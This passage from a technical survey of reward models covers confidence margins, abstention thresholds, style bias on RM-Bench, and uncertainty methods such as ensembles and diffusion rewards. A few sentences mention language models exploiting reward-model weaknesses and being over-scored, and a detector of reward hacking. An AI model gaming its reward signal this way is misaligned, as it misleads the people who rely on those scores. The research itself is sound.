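2. Pool all the answers and rank them by confidence.
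3. Give each answer its AURC weight for that rank.
4. Use the weight as the reward if the answer is correct, and minus the weight if it is wrong.
5. Update the model toward answers with higher rewards than the others to the same prompt.

With six pooled answers, the most confident one gets a reward of 2.45 if correct and −2.45 if wrong, while the least confident gets 0.17 or −0.17. AURC only penalizes errors, so a lucky guess and a confident correct answer would get the same reward. Rewarding correct answers as well encourages the model to raise its confidence when it is right. Averaged over a batch, this reward is 1 − 2 × AURC, so maximizing it has the same best solution as minimizing AURC.

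When all the sampled answers to a prompt are correct, a standard reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one gives no training signal, because every answer gets the same reward. RLSR still gives these answers different rewards based on their confidence. However, the update in step 5 rescales the rewards for each prompt to the same spread, which undoes some of the extra weight on confident answers.

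Luo and colleagues report a substantially better risk-coverage trade-off than they got from training on correctness alone or on correctness plus calibration, including on tasks outside the training set.

Reward model training could use the same idea by ranking the pairs in a batch by margin and weighting their losses by rank. This would probably require cleaner labels than most preference datasets have, because a mislabeled pair with a large margin would get one of the largest weights in the batch. Training would then push hardest against some of the model's best-supported predictions.

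### Selective metrics and reward-model benchmarks

None of the six benchmarks described earlier reports AURC, AUGRC or accuracy at a chosen coverage. PPE comes closest, since its twelve metrics include an AUROC and three measures of confidence. But the AUROC measures how well scores separate correct responses from incorrect ones, not correct verdicts from wrong ones, and the confidence measures concern how reliably a reward model ranks the 20 language models that wrote the responses. Selective results for reward models come from individual papers, such as the one on WildReward.

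It is also unknown whether selective metrics predict how good a language model will be after training with a given reward model. Frick and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment. They had nine reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. They then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without using scores. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models with each other and with three untrained ones.

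Among the metrics based on human votes, plain pairwise accuracy predicted the final ratings best. Two of the confidence measures also predicted them somewhat, but no better than accuracy did. Results on a reward model's weakest domains predicted the ratings better than its average did, which is another reason to report domains separately. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any domain where its reward model is weak.

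This is only weak evidence against selective metrics. Frick and colleagues tested neither AURC nor any other measure of how well margins rank verdicts. They also trained on every pair, so a reward model had no advantage if its small margins marked its likely errors. Nine reward models are also too few to separate good predictors from mediocre ones. The best overall correlation they report, 0.77, has a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. A direct test would filter each reward model's pairs by margin before training, then check whether the reward models with the lowest selective risk at the resulting coverage produced the best language models.

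## When a large margin is wrong

Abstaining on small margins removes an error only if the reward model scored the two responses almost equally. Some flaws make the model score the wrong response much higher, and a threshold high enough to catch those errors would make it abstain too often to be useful. The best-measured flaw of this kind is a bias toward long, heavily formatted answers.

### A bonus for style

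The Hard pairs of RM-Bench test this bias toward elaborate style directly, because the worse response is the more elaborate one. In the chat domain, the short correct responses average 40 tokens (pieces of words) and the long, formatted wrong ones average 489. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranks 88.9% of Easy pairs correctly but only 42.1% of Hard ones. In the 2024 evaluation by Liu and colleagues, 13 of the 20 best models scored below 50% on Hard pairs. The top-ranked model got 28.4% of the Hard mathematics pairs right and 30.7% of the Hard code pairs. For *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 36 reward models using six losses, three base models and two datasets, and 34 of them scored below 50% on Hard pairs.

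Suppose a model adds a fixed bonus b to the score of the more elaborate response, and let q be the better response's lead on substance alone. The signed margin is then

Easy: q + b,  Normal: q,  Hard: q − b.

With q = 1 and b = 3, the signed margins are +4, +1 and −2. The model's wrong verdict on the Hard pair has twice the margin of its correct verdict on the Normal pair, so a threshold of 1.5 would keep the error and drop the correct verdict.

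The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of the bonus. If q follows a bell curve with the same spread for all three kinds of pair, 88.9% accuracy on Easy pairs means an average signed margin of 1.22 standard deviations, and 42.1% on Hard pairs means −0.20. The midpoint, 0.51, is the average lead on substance, and half the difference, 0.71, is the bonus. Style therefore moves this model's scores more than correctness does. The estimate implies 69.5% accuracy on Normal pairs, close to the actual 71.9%, so a constant bonus is a fair description.

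Other surface preferences have the same effect. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, also in the 2024 top 20, scores 57.5% on Easy pairs and 69.4% on Hard ones, as if it penalized elaborate style. WildReward-4B learned to prefer answering over refusing when Peng and colleagues left complaints about justified refusals in its training data. Its accuracy fell sharply on pairs where it should prefer a refusal, as described earlier, but rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on pairs where it should prefer an answer.

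Whether a style bonus is a mistake depends on the labels. RM-Bench defines the better response by correctness, but if voters on a chat website like formatted answers, a bonus for formatting helps predict their votes.

A working system can't tell Easy pairs from Hard ones without the label, but it can check whether the model chose the more elaborate response, which helps predict whether the choice is correct. RM-Bench has as many Easy pairs as Hard ones. Out of 100 of each, the Skywork model picks the elaborate response correctly about 89 times and incorrectly 58 times, and the plainer one correctly 42 times and incorrectly 11 times. The model is therefore right 61% of the time when it picks the elaborate response and 79% when it picks the plainer one. Fitting a separate Platt curve to each group would account for this difference. The percentages would differ in real traffic, where better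 answers may tend to be longer.

Training can reduce the bias too. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, trained on a dataset built to counter six known biases, scores 50.2% on Hard pairs in Liu and colleagues' evaluation and 56.9% in Peng and colleagues'. WildReward-8B reaches 69.7%, which Peng and colleagues attribute to real users complaining about long but wrong answers. Giving a model separate outputs for correctness and verbosity has worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that the correctness scores of one such model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, separated good from bad responses only in the safety domain.

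### How abstention can harm a subgroup

Under the theorem of Jones and colleagues described earlier, selective accuracy falls as the threshold rises if full-coverage accuracy is below 50% and the signed margins have a symmetric distribution such as the bell curve. It still falls if the distribution is skewed toward errors.

Under the bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, the log-odds that a verdict with margin τ is correct are 2μτ/s². If μ is negative, a larger margin makes the verdict less likely to be right. A Platt curve fitted to a group with negative μ would have a negative slope.

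The mean margin can be positive across a whole test set but negative for one group within it. The next table applies the same thresholds, in standard deviations, to equal numbers of Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. It assumes that the margins in each group follow a bell curve, with equal spread across groups and means chosen to match the Skywork model's three accuracies.

| Threshold | Coverage | All pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard |
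|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 67.6% | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| 1 | 44% | 78.7% | 97.8% | 85.5% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 12% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 94.0% | 28.0% |

Overall accuracy improves by 21 points, while accuracy on Hard pairs drops by 14 points. At the highest threshold, nearly nine in ten of the remaining errors are on Hard pairs. The overall curve alone makes abstention appear to work very well because it doesn't show Hard pairs separately.

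These are predictions, since no accuracy-coverage curve for a reward model on RM-Bench Hard, or on any comparable subgroup, seems to have been published. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of model. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests Jev, a model that returns a decision and a confidence value, as a detector of misbehavior by AI systems. Its confidence separated right from wrong decisions well on reward hacking (AUROC 0.878) and jailbreaks (0.846). On social bias the AUROC was 0.355, and the most confident tenth of decisions were all wrong. The generic question given to Jev did not describe what the social-bias labels measured, so its confidence applied to a different question. A reward model that has learned to score style has much the same problem, because its margin reflects style rather than what the labels measure.

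*Jev-ToM* (2026) evaluates the same model on questions about what other people know and believe. A confidence cutoff of 0.90 kept about 47% of answers on each of two benchmarks, ToMATO and SimpleToM. Of the answers kept, 1.8% were wrong on ToMATO and 34.9% were wrong on SimpleToM, so coverage did not reflect the difference in error rates.

A group that starts above 50% can still fall further behind. Jones and colleagues compare each filter with a neutral reference, which makes the same total numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts but draws them without regard to group. If both groups start above 50%, the filter can match this reference for the worse group at every threshold only if

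(density of the other group's signed margins at zero) / (density of the worse group's) ≤ (other group's error rate) / (worse group's error rate).

WildReward-8B has error rates of 16.5% on Easy pairs and 30.3% on Hard pairs, so the right-hand side is 0.54. If the margins follow bell curves of equal spread, the left-hand side is 0.71 and the condition fails. Accuracy on Hard pairs would then rise with the threshold, but by less than under the neutral reference.

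Jones and colleagues addressed this by retraining their models with group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The retrained models had similar accuracy across groups before abstention, and abstaining then improved the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets. The method needs group labels during training. For style, a developer could generate them by rewriting responses, as Liu and colleagues did.

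Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps every group's error rate within one limit by answering less often for groups with more errors. For a group like the Hard pairs in the table, where accuracy falls as the threshold rises, meeting a 10% limit may require abstaining on every pair. Unequal abstention is also a problem in itself. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that when a model is least certain about under-represented groups, abstention can amplify existing disparities, because the people deciding those cases get no help from the model.

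### How wide the wrong margins are

Afsharrad and colleagues measured the margins of misranked pairs. They trained two reward models from Llama-3.1-8B on the same human ratings, one with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and one with an ordinal loss that learns how large a score gap corresponds to "slightly better", "better" and so on. On RewardBench, the Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors, with an average margin of 3.8 and some margins as wide as 20. Under the logistic function, a margin of 3.8 corresponds to 98% confidence, and a margin of 20 should be wrong about once in 500 million pairs.

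The ordinal model made 282 errors, with an average margin of 0.5 and none above 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that it errs only on ambiguous pairs. But the ordinal loss comes with a penalty on large thresholds, which can shrink the whole scale, and they don't compare these margins with those of the correct verdicts. If both shrank in the same proportion, abstention would work no better than before.

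A further test partly addresses this by fitting only the ordinal thresholds to the frozen scores of models trained with other losses. The best of these models predicted the strength of the human preference to within one level on 48.7% of test pairs, compared with 72.5% for the ordinal model. The gap suggests a real difference in the information the margins contain, although fitting thresholds without a slope can't fully correct for differences in the scores' units.

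Large-margin errors are not the norm in every dataset. Zhu and colleagues plotted the log-odds of their judge's verdicts and found that most errors were low-confidence decisions, while correct verdicts clustered at larger values. Their plot covers training examples from ordinary preference data, where few pairs are designed to set style against correctness.

### Unfamiliar text and over-scored models

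A reward model may also be given text unlike its training data. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this on a small reward model that compares summaries. They translated the prompts, the responses or both from English into French, Spanish and German.

| Translated part | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
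|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The study also tested English text with words randomly inserted, deleted and replaced. With light corruption of the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy corruption, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent. Mildly unfamiliar responses are therefore riskier for a fixed threshold than very unfamiliar ones, because they still produce wide margins. The study covers one model and doesn't report how well ranking verdicts by margin separated correct ones from wrong ones.

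LeVine and colleagues tried −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂) as a warning signal, which depends on the absolute level of the two scores as well as the gap between them. It separated translated responses from English ones with an AUROC of 0.73. Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the absolute level of the scores, so this result may not carry over to another model.

*Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested reward models on 69 distribution shifts. The models performed very well on extreme shifts but failed on several designed to test for specific mistakes, such as prompts that offer the model $100 for answering incorrectly. They tended to prefer text to which a language model assigns high probability. On most data such text is also better, which partly explains the good results, but the preference causes errors when the more probable text is worse.

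Some reward models over-score nearly everything a particular language model writes. In *CHARM* (unrelated to the role-playing model ChARM), Xiao Zhu, Chenmien Tan and colleagues (2025) compared reward scores with Chatbot Arena ratings. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO received higher reward scores than some models that voters rated well above it. The over-scored models had all gone through preference optimization, which may have trained them to write text that reward models score highly.

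Their correction has four steps.

1. Compute from the Arena ratings how often the over-scored model should beat a reference model.
2. Average σ(score gap) over many prompts to get the win rate that the reward model implies.
3. Find the constant that, added to the over-scored model's scores, makes the two rates agree.
4. Relabel the pairs with the adjusted scores and retrain the reward model on them.

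On RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B improved from 68.7% to 73.9% in the chat domain and from 47.5% to 49.3% on Hard pairs. But Hard accuracy fell for three of the five reward models, and the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy grew for four. One possible reason is that Arena voters themselves favor style, and the correction would pass on that preference.

### Picking the best of many responses

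Best-of-N sampling picks the highest-scoring response, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the reward model overestimates it. Suppose quality and scoring error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The top response out of 16 then has an expected score of 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. With 100 responses, the top response's expected error grows to 1.77.

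In this simple case, half of any score gap is error on average, whether or not the responses were selected, so a calibration curve fitted on random pairs still holds. The curve becomes unreliable when errors have a long tail. Suppose one response in 100 triggers a flaw in the reward model that adds 5 points to its score. Only 2% of random pairs contain such a response, so a test on random pairs would barely detect the problem. The chance that a pool contains at least one is 15% for a pool of 16 and 63% for a pool of 100, and that response will usually score highest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) cites earlier findings that output quality can decline when N, the pool size, is too large.

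Margins offer little protection when pairs are selected for their large score gaps. When Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train a language model, they drew eight responses to each prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. If scores are normally distributed, the gap in such a pair averages 2.5 times the gap between two random responses, so nearly every pair would pass a threshold set at the median gap for random pairs. A threshold for pairs like these therefore needs to be tested on pairs selected the same way.

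### The same pair under different training data

A single score per response can't represent some patterns of preference, and in those cases the margin depends on which pairs the training set contains. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* for the best possible Bradley-Terry fit with unlimited data. The fit matches each response's average win rate against the responses in the training mix, but it may not match the result for a particular pair.

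Three annotators might rank three responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting score margin between A and B then depends on the mix of comparisons in the training data.

| Share of A, B and C in training | Score of A minus score of B | Implied chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| One-third each | 0 | 50% |
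| 10%, 80%, 10% | +0.48 | 62% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | −0.96 | 28% |

The true figure is 67% in every row. In the last row, most training comparisons involve C, which usually beats A and loses to B, so B looks much stronger than A. The model therefore scores B well above A, and more data from the same mix would not change that. Munos and colleagues propose a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the preference directly. Its ideal prediction for A against B doesn't depend on how often C appeared, though the order of the responses can affect such models' predictions.

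Margins also vary when the scores rank everything correctly. Pukdee and colleagues analyze training pairs in which the chosen response is the best of N samples and the rejected one is a separate random sample. If no single response is very common, the fitted margin is close to

(N − 1) × log(F₁/F₂),

where F₁ and F₂ are the shares of samples that are no better than each response. For responses at the 90th and 60th percentiles, the margin is 0.4 with N = 2, 1.2 with N = 4 and 6.1 with N = 16. A threshold of 1.1 would decline this pair in the first case and answer it in the others, although nothing about the responses has changed.

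Developers usually take the rejected response from the same N samples as the chosen one. The better response then always wins, and training can keep lowering the loss by widening the score margin. How wide the margin gets depends on the limits of the network and the length of training, so it is a poor indicator of how many people would agree with the preference. Developers who change how they build the training pairs should choose the abstention threshold again.

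### Wrong and contested labels

When a large-margin verdict disagrees with the label, the label is sometimes wrong. Suppose 5% of test labels are wrong at random. A model that is right on 76% of all pairs will have a measured accuracy of 73.4%, and label mistakes will account for 14% of its apparent errors. If the model is right on 99.5% of its widest-margin pairs, its measured accuracy on them will be 94.6%, and label mistakes will account for 91% of the apparent errors. No threshold can raise measured accuracy above 95%, so a curve that flattens at high thresholds may do so more because of label mistakes than because of the model's own errors.

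A reward model can be more reliable than the labels it was trained on. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of their training labels with random ones, their ordinal model performed as well as it had with clean labels. If they had tested it against equally noisy labels, it would have appeared to make many confident mistakes.

Contested labels are harder to handle because nobody has made a mistake. Munos and colleagues describe a population in which a third of people always prefer one response and the rest have no preference and choose at random. The favored response gets two-thirds of the votes, the same share it would get if two-thirds of people firmly preferred it and one-third firmly preferred the other. A confident verdict does little harm in the first population but overrides the preference of a third of people in the second, and the two populations can't be told apart from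 a single vote per pair.

An evaluator can check for wrong labels by rereading the errors with the widest margins. For contested pairs, the evaluator can collect several votes on each pair, ask voters whether they have a preference at all, and compare the model's confidence in its preferred response with that response's share of the votes.

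## Other confidence signals compared with the margin

A reward model can give two responses nearly the same score because they are about equally good, or because it has learned too little to distinguish them. Statisticians call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the preferences themselves. The margin doesn't separate the two, so researchers have built reward models that output a measure of uncertainty along with each score. The main published tests of these models don't compare that measure with the margin for choosing which pairs to decline.

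### Two kinds of doubt in one number

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic and Simona Halep won the singles titles, so they are equally good answers, and the ideal margin between them is zero however much training data the model has. A hypothetical epistemic case is a model trained almost entirely on English that has to compare two answers to a tax question in Icelandic. It may score them almost equally even if one is plainly wrong.

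A wide margin can also come with high epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one reward model scores response 1 higher by 6 points, and a second, trained on the same data from a different random start, scores response 2 higher by 4. The training data didn't determine which response is better, but this can't be seen from either margin alone.

Reward models can also score equally good answers far apart. Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová won the 2019 women's doubles together, yet a Skywork reward model scored Hsieh −8.2 and Strýcová −1.7. The logistic function converts that gap of 6.5 into 99.8% confidence that Strýcová is the better answer.

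This may be a general weakness of models that output one score. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that these models predict similar rewards whether annotators agree or disagree on a pair, so a margin filter would be poor at finding the contested pairs. Models that predict a distribution identified those pairs well, and all but one were about as accurate as the single-score models.

Given several predictions for the same pair, one can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The usual measure is entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50:50 prediction and 0 for a certain one:

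epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

If ten models all give response 1 a 50% chance of winning, the entropy of their average prediction and the average entropy of their individual predictions are both 1 bit. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, so it is zero. If five models give response 1 a 95% chance and five give it 5%, the average prediction is still 50%, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.71 bits.

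*AERO* (2026), which studies how to choose pairs for labeling, uses this definition. It favors pairs with high epistemic uncertainty, because labeling a pair that is simply ambiguous teaches the model little. The distinction matters less for abstention. A verdict on either of these two pairs would be right about half the time, so a system should decline both, but one that measured only epistemic uncertainty would still judge the first.

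### Predicting a distribution of rewards

A distributional reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to output a mean and standard deviation for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. Other designs predict a fixed set of quantiles or, like OPRM, a probability for each rating.

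The training loss determines whether the standard deviation measures uncertainty. Lou and colleagues tried two losses. Maximum likelihood favors a standard deviation that matches the typical distance between the predicted mean and the human rating. The other loss draws a score from the predicted distribution and penalizes its squared distance from the rating. For a mean μ, standard deviation s and rating R, that penalty averages (μ − R)² + s², which pushes the standard deviation toward zero even when the mean is far from the rating. The second loss gave higher accuracy on RewardBench, 92.9% against 91.7% from one starting model and 89.9% against 87.6% from another, but Lou and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood version for their uncertainty tests.

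If the two scores follow independent normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, then

P(r₁ > r₂) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The confidence in a verdict therefore depends on the margin between the means divided by the combined spread. Take one pair with a margin of 1.5 and spreads of 1.2 and 1.6, and another with a margin of 1.0 and spreads of 0.3 and 0.4. The combined spreads are 2.0 and 0.5, so the probabilities are 77% and 98%. A plain margin filter would decline the second pair first, and this one would decline the first.

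If every response has the same spread, the denominator is constant, so ranking pairs by this probability gives the same order as ranking them by margin, and the two accuracy-coverage curves are identical. The distribution can improve abstention only if the combined spread varies between pairs and tends to be larger where a given margin is less reliable.

Dividing the margin by the predicted spread could help on prompts where the model spaces its scores too widely, which inflates the margin. The ratio stays correct if the predicted spreads are too large by the same factor, but this isn't guaranteed.

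Lou and colleagues tested filtering on 2,000 held-out prompts. They removed any prompt where the uncertainty of either response exceeded a threshold, and accuracy on the remaining prompts was higher at low thresholds. This filter doesn't use the margin, so it would keep a pair with a margin of 0.1 if both uncertainties were low, and remove a pair with a margin of 10 if either was high. They did not compare it with a margin filter, so the test shows only that uncertainty is related to errors.

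### Diffusion Reward Models

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids assuming a shape for the distribution by using a diffusion model, a kind of network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples and is best known for generating images. Scoring a response takes three steps.

1. A frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model, with its scoring layer removed, converts the prompt and response into a vector.
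2. A small network of about 12 million parameters starts from random noise and removes some of it in each of ten steps, guided by the vector, until a reward remains.
3. The system repeats step 2 from 32 random starts, which gives 32 sampled rewards.

The ordinary score is the average of the samples. The samples run in parallel, so the whole process takes 64 milliseconds, compared with 39 for a standard reward model of the same size.

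For a pair, let p be the estimated probability that a reward sampled for the chosen response is higher than one sampled for the rejected response. The uncertainty score is

U = 1 − |2p − 1|.

U is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when one response always wins. Although p depends on the label, U doesn't, since p = 0.9 and p = 0.1 both give 0.2. This makes U a valid abstention signal, like the absolute margin. In best-of-N tests, the uncertainty is the estimated probability that the runner-up's reward exceeds the winner's.

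Wang, He and colleagues abstained on the most uncertain decisions first and measured percentage accuracy on the rest. The last five rows are PPE's correctness tasks, where the model must pick a correct response from many.

| Test | 100% coverage | 90% | 80% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMB helpfulness, pairs | 80.80 | 83.58 | 86.02 | 88.11 |
| RMB harmlessness, pairs | 73.97 | 76.33 | 77.61 | 78.52 |
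| RMB helpfulness, best-of-N | 65.67 | 67.91 | 69.77 | 72.15 |
| RMB harmlessness, best-of-N | 61.24 | 64.41 | 66.54 | 68.23 |
| PPE, MATH | 50.78 | 53.15 | 55.37 | 56.98 |
| PPE, GPQA | 44.73 | 45.34 | 46.83 | 48.32 |
| PPE, MMLU-Pro | 60.94 | 62.26 | 63.66 | 62.85 |
| PPE, IFEval | 62.89 | 62.69 | 62.93 | 64.25 |
| PPE, MBPP+ | 69.43 | 69.96 | 70.20 | 70.42 |

On RMB pairs, the signal clearly helps identify the pairs the model is more likely to get wrong. By subtraction, the model would have been right on about 64% of the helpfulness pairs and 63% of the harmlessness pairs it declined, well below its accuracy on the pairs it answered.

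The PPE gains average 2.81 points and are less certain, because each task has only about 510 prompts. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy falls between 80% and 70% coverage because about 69% of the roughly 50 decisions dropped in that step were correct. With so few decisions, that dip could easily be due to chance. The overall gains on MMLU-Pro, IFEval and MBPP+ could easily be due to chance too. The answered and declined prompts differ in accuracy by more than two standard errors only on MATH and GPQA.

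Wang, He and colleagues conclude that the full distributions provide reliability information "beyond mean reward". The experiment can't support that conclusion, because they did not also rank the same decisions by the margin between the mean rewards. If U and the margin put the pairs in nearly the same order, ranking by the margin would have produced nearly the same table.

A rough comparison gives no reason to expect U to beat the margin. If signed margins followed a bell curve with the same starting accuracies, a plain margin filter would reach 89.0% on the helpfulness pairs at 70% coverage and 81.1% on the harmlessness pairs, compared with 88.1% and 78.5% for U. A filter on real margins might do worse than this estimate, as WildReward's did, so the comparison doesn't show that U is worse than the margin.

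A second experiment in the same paper does test the spread against the mean, though without abstention. In best-of-N selection, Wang, He and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each response's mean reward, then chose the response with the highest result. This raised accuracy in all nine settings they report, but by only 0.06 to 0.38 points. The spread seems to provide a little information that the mean lacks.

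The distributions were also compared with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. The sampled rewards fell into separate clusters for 38% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63% of responses that received both high and low ratings. This is decent evidence that the model captures aleatoric uncertainty. The match was weaker for correctness ratings, where using a single distribution for every response came closer to the human ratings than the model's distributions did on two of three measures.

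### Ensembles, and disagreement that doesn't matter

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same task with some random variation. The models should agree when the training data determine the answer but may differ otherwise, so their disagreement is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built ensembles to study how language models exploit reward model errors. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

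One can estimate an ensemble's chance of being right by converting each member's score difference to a probability and averaging the probabilities. Suppose five members all favor response 1 by 3 points. Each member's probability for response 1 is 95%, so the average is also 95%. If the score differences are instead 7, 6, 5, −1 and −2, the average difference is still 3, but the average probability is only 68%. The average probability is therefore lower when members disagree, and it is also lower when each member's own probability is close to 50%.

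Measuring disagreement between ensemble members from their raw scores can be badly misleading, because Bradley-Terry training allows each member's scores on a prompt to be shifted by a different constant. Suppose three members score a pair as follows.

| Model | Response 1 | Response 2 | Difference | Centered scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 1 | +0.5, −0.5 |
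| C | −3 | −4 | 1 | +0.5, −0.5 |

The members agree exactly on how much better response 1 is, but each response's scores have a standard deviation of 5 across members, so the normal formula would give response 1 only a 56% chance of winning. That formula assumes independent errors, whereas here the two scores rise and fall together. Taking the lowest score across members, a common precaution, would always use model C's score.

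Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants by adding a small penalty to the training loss:

penalty = η × (chosen score + rejected score)², with η a small positive number.

The penalty is lowest when the two scores are equally far above and below zero, so it pulls every member toward the same center. It acts only on training prompts, and the members' score levels might still differ on new ones. For abstention, a more direct remedy is to subtract each member's average score on the pair, as in the last column, or to take the standard deviation of the score differences. Both give zero disagreement here. Models trained by regression on ratings don't need this correction, because the regression loss pulls the level of the scores toward that of the ratings, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski explain.

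The members of an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. In one example from Eisenstein and colleagues, every member gave a positive score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Members that share a pretrained model are especially likely to make the same mistakes. An ensemble is a poor defense against a bias toward length and formatting because all its members can learn that bias from the same data.

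### RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of attaching an uncertainty u to each reward r:

- **Ensemble of heads:** 20 small networks score the same frozen embedding, the vector a language model produces for a prompt and response. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of their scores.
- **Ensemble of adapters:** eight sets of small trainable additions to the language model's layers, each with its own scoring layer.
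- **Dropout:** the system scores each response 20 times, randomly switching off parts of the final embedding each time. The underlying model is one trained with DPO, whose preferences imply a reward.
- **Bayesian linear head:** one linear scoring layer with a probability distribution over its weights. The uncertainty is large when the embedding points in directions in which the training pairs rarely differed.

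Each method gives every response an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β sets the width. A verdict counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap, which happens when

margin > β × (u₁ + u₂).

This rule sets a margin threshold that varies by pair. With β = 2 and uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.3, the threshold is 1.0, so a margin of 1.5 counts as confident. With uncertainties of 0.5 and 0.4, the threshold rises to 1.8 and the same margin falls below it. If every response had the same uncertainty, the rule would be an ordinary margin filter.

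When the intervals don't overlap, response 1 stays ahead even at the least favorable rewards within them, so most people probably prefer it, but the majority may be small. For example, a margin of 0.2 with tiny uncertainties counts as confident under the non-overlap rule, yet the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 45% of labels will favor response 2. A system whose verdicts should match individual labels therefore also needs a minimum margin.

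The Bayesian head also has a problem similar to that of ensembles. Two responses to the same prompt share whatever the embedding encodes about the prompt. Training pairs never differ in those features, so training doesn't reduce the head's uncertainty about them. That uncertainty widens both responses' intervals, even though it cancels in the margin. Calculating the uncertainty for the difference between the two embeddings would avoid this.

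*RewardUQ* sorts all verdicts into four groups and reports each group's share of all pairs. The numbers below are for the hypothetical model from the first section, which answers 600 of 1,000 pairs.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 51% | 9% |
| Unconfident | 25% | 15% |

The two rates in the confident row sum to a coverage of 60%, and selective accuracy is 51/60, or 85%. The confident-and-wrong rate of 9% is the generalized risk that AUGRC averages. The four rates describe a single point on an accuracy-coverage curve, and changing β would move that point.

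To rank methods, *RewardUQ* combines these rates into one score. With accuracy a on all pairs,

score = (confident and right) / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − (confident and wrong) / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

The model in the table scores 0.40, and it would score 0.33 if it were confident in every verdict. Abstaining thus improves its score.

The study trained models on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. It started from general-purpose Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork models of up to 8 billion parameters already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The Bayesian head did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads when the models were trained on UltraFeedback.

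The starting model mattered most. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads both use a frozen embedding, and both improved greatly when that embedding came from a Skywork reward model. With a general-purpose starting model, the adapter ensemble and dropout did better because they adjust the language model itself. Someone with a limited budget would probably gain more from a good starting model than from a more elaborate measure of uncertainty.

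These rankings don't compare the methods at equal coverage. The study used β = 2 for the ensemble of heads and dropout but β = 0.5 for the Bayesian head, so a method's score depends partly on its threshold. *RewardUQ* mentions the margin as an uncertainty measure that others have used, but doesn't test it. The same code could test it by giving every response the same u.

### A near comparison on tied answers

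Viswanathan and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison, but for recognizing ties rather than avoiding errors. They score each response four times with dropout and use the variation to estimate the score's uncertainty. They then use the normal distribution to calculate the probability that two rewards differ by less than a chosen amount. They put responses in the same cluster, and give them the same final reward, only if this probability is high enough for every pair in the cluster. Giving two responses the same reward amounts to abstaining on that pair.

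The baseline treats two responses as tied if their raw scores differ by at most 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt. The test data are the Ties prompts of RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Correct answer clearly above wrong one: raw | Clustered | Equally good or bad answers tied: raw | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
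| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

Clustering identifies more ties but loses some correct distinctions, and the average of the two measures improves for all four models. Viswanathan and colleagues chose the 10% tolerance because it gave the raw scores their best result in most settings, so the baseline is fair.

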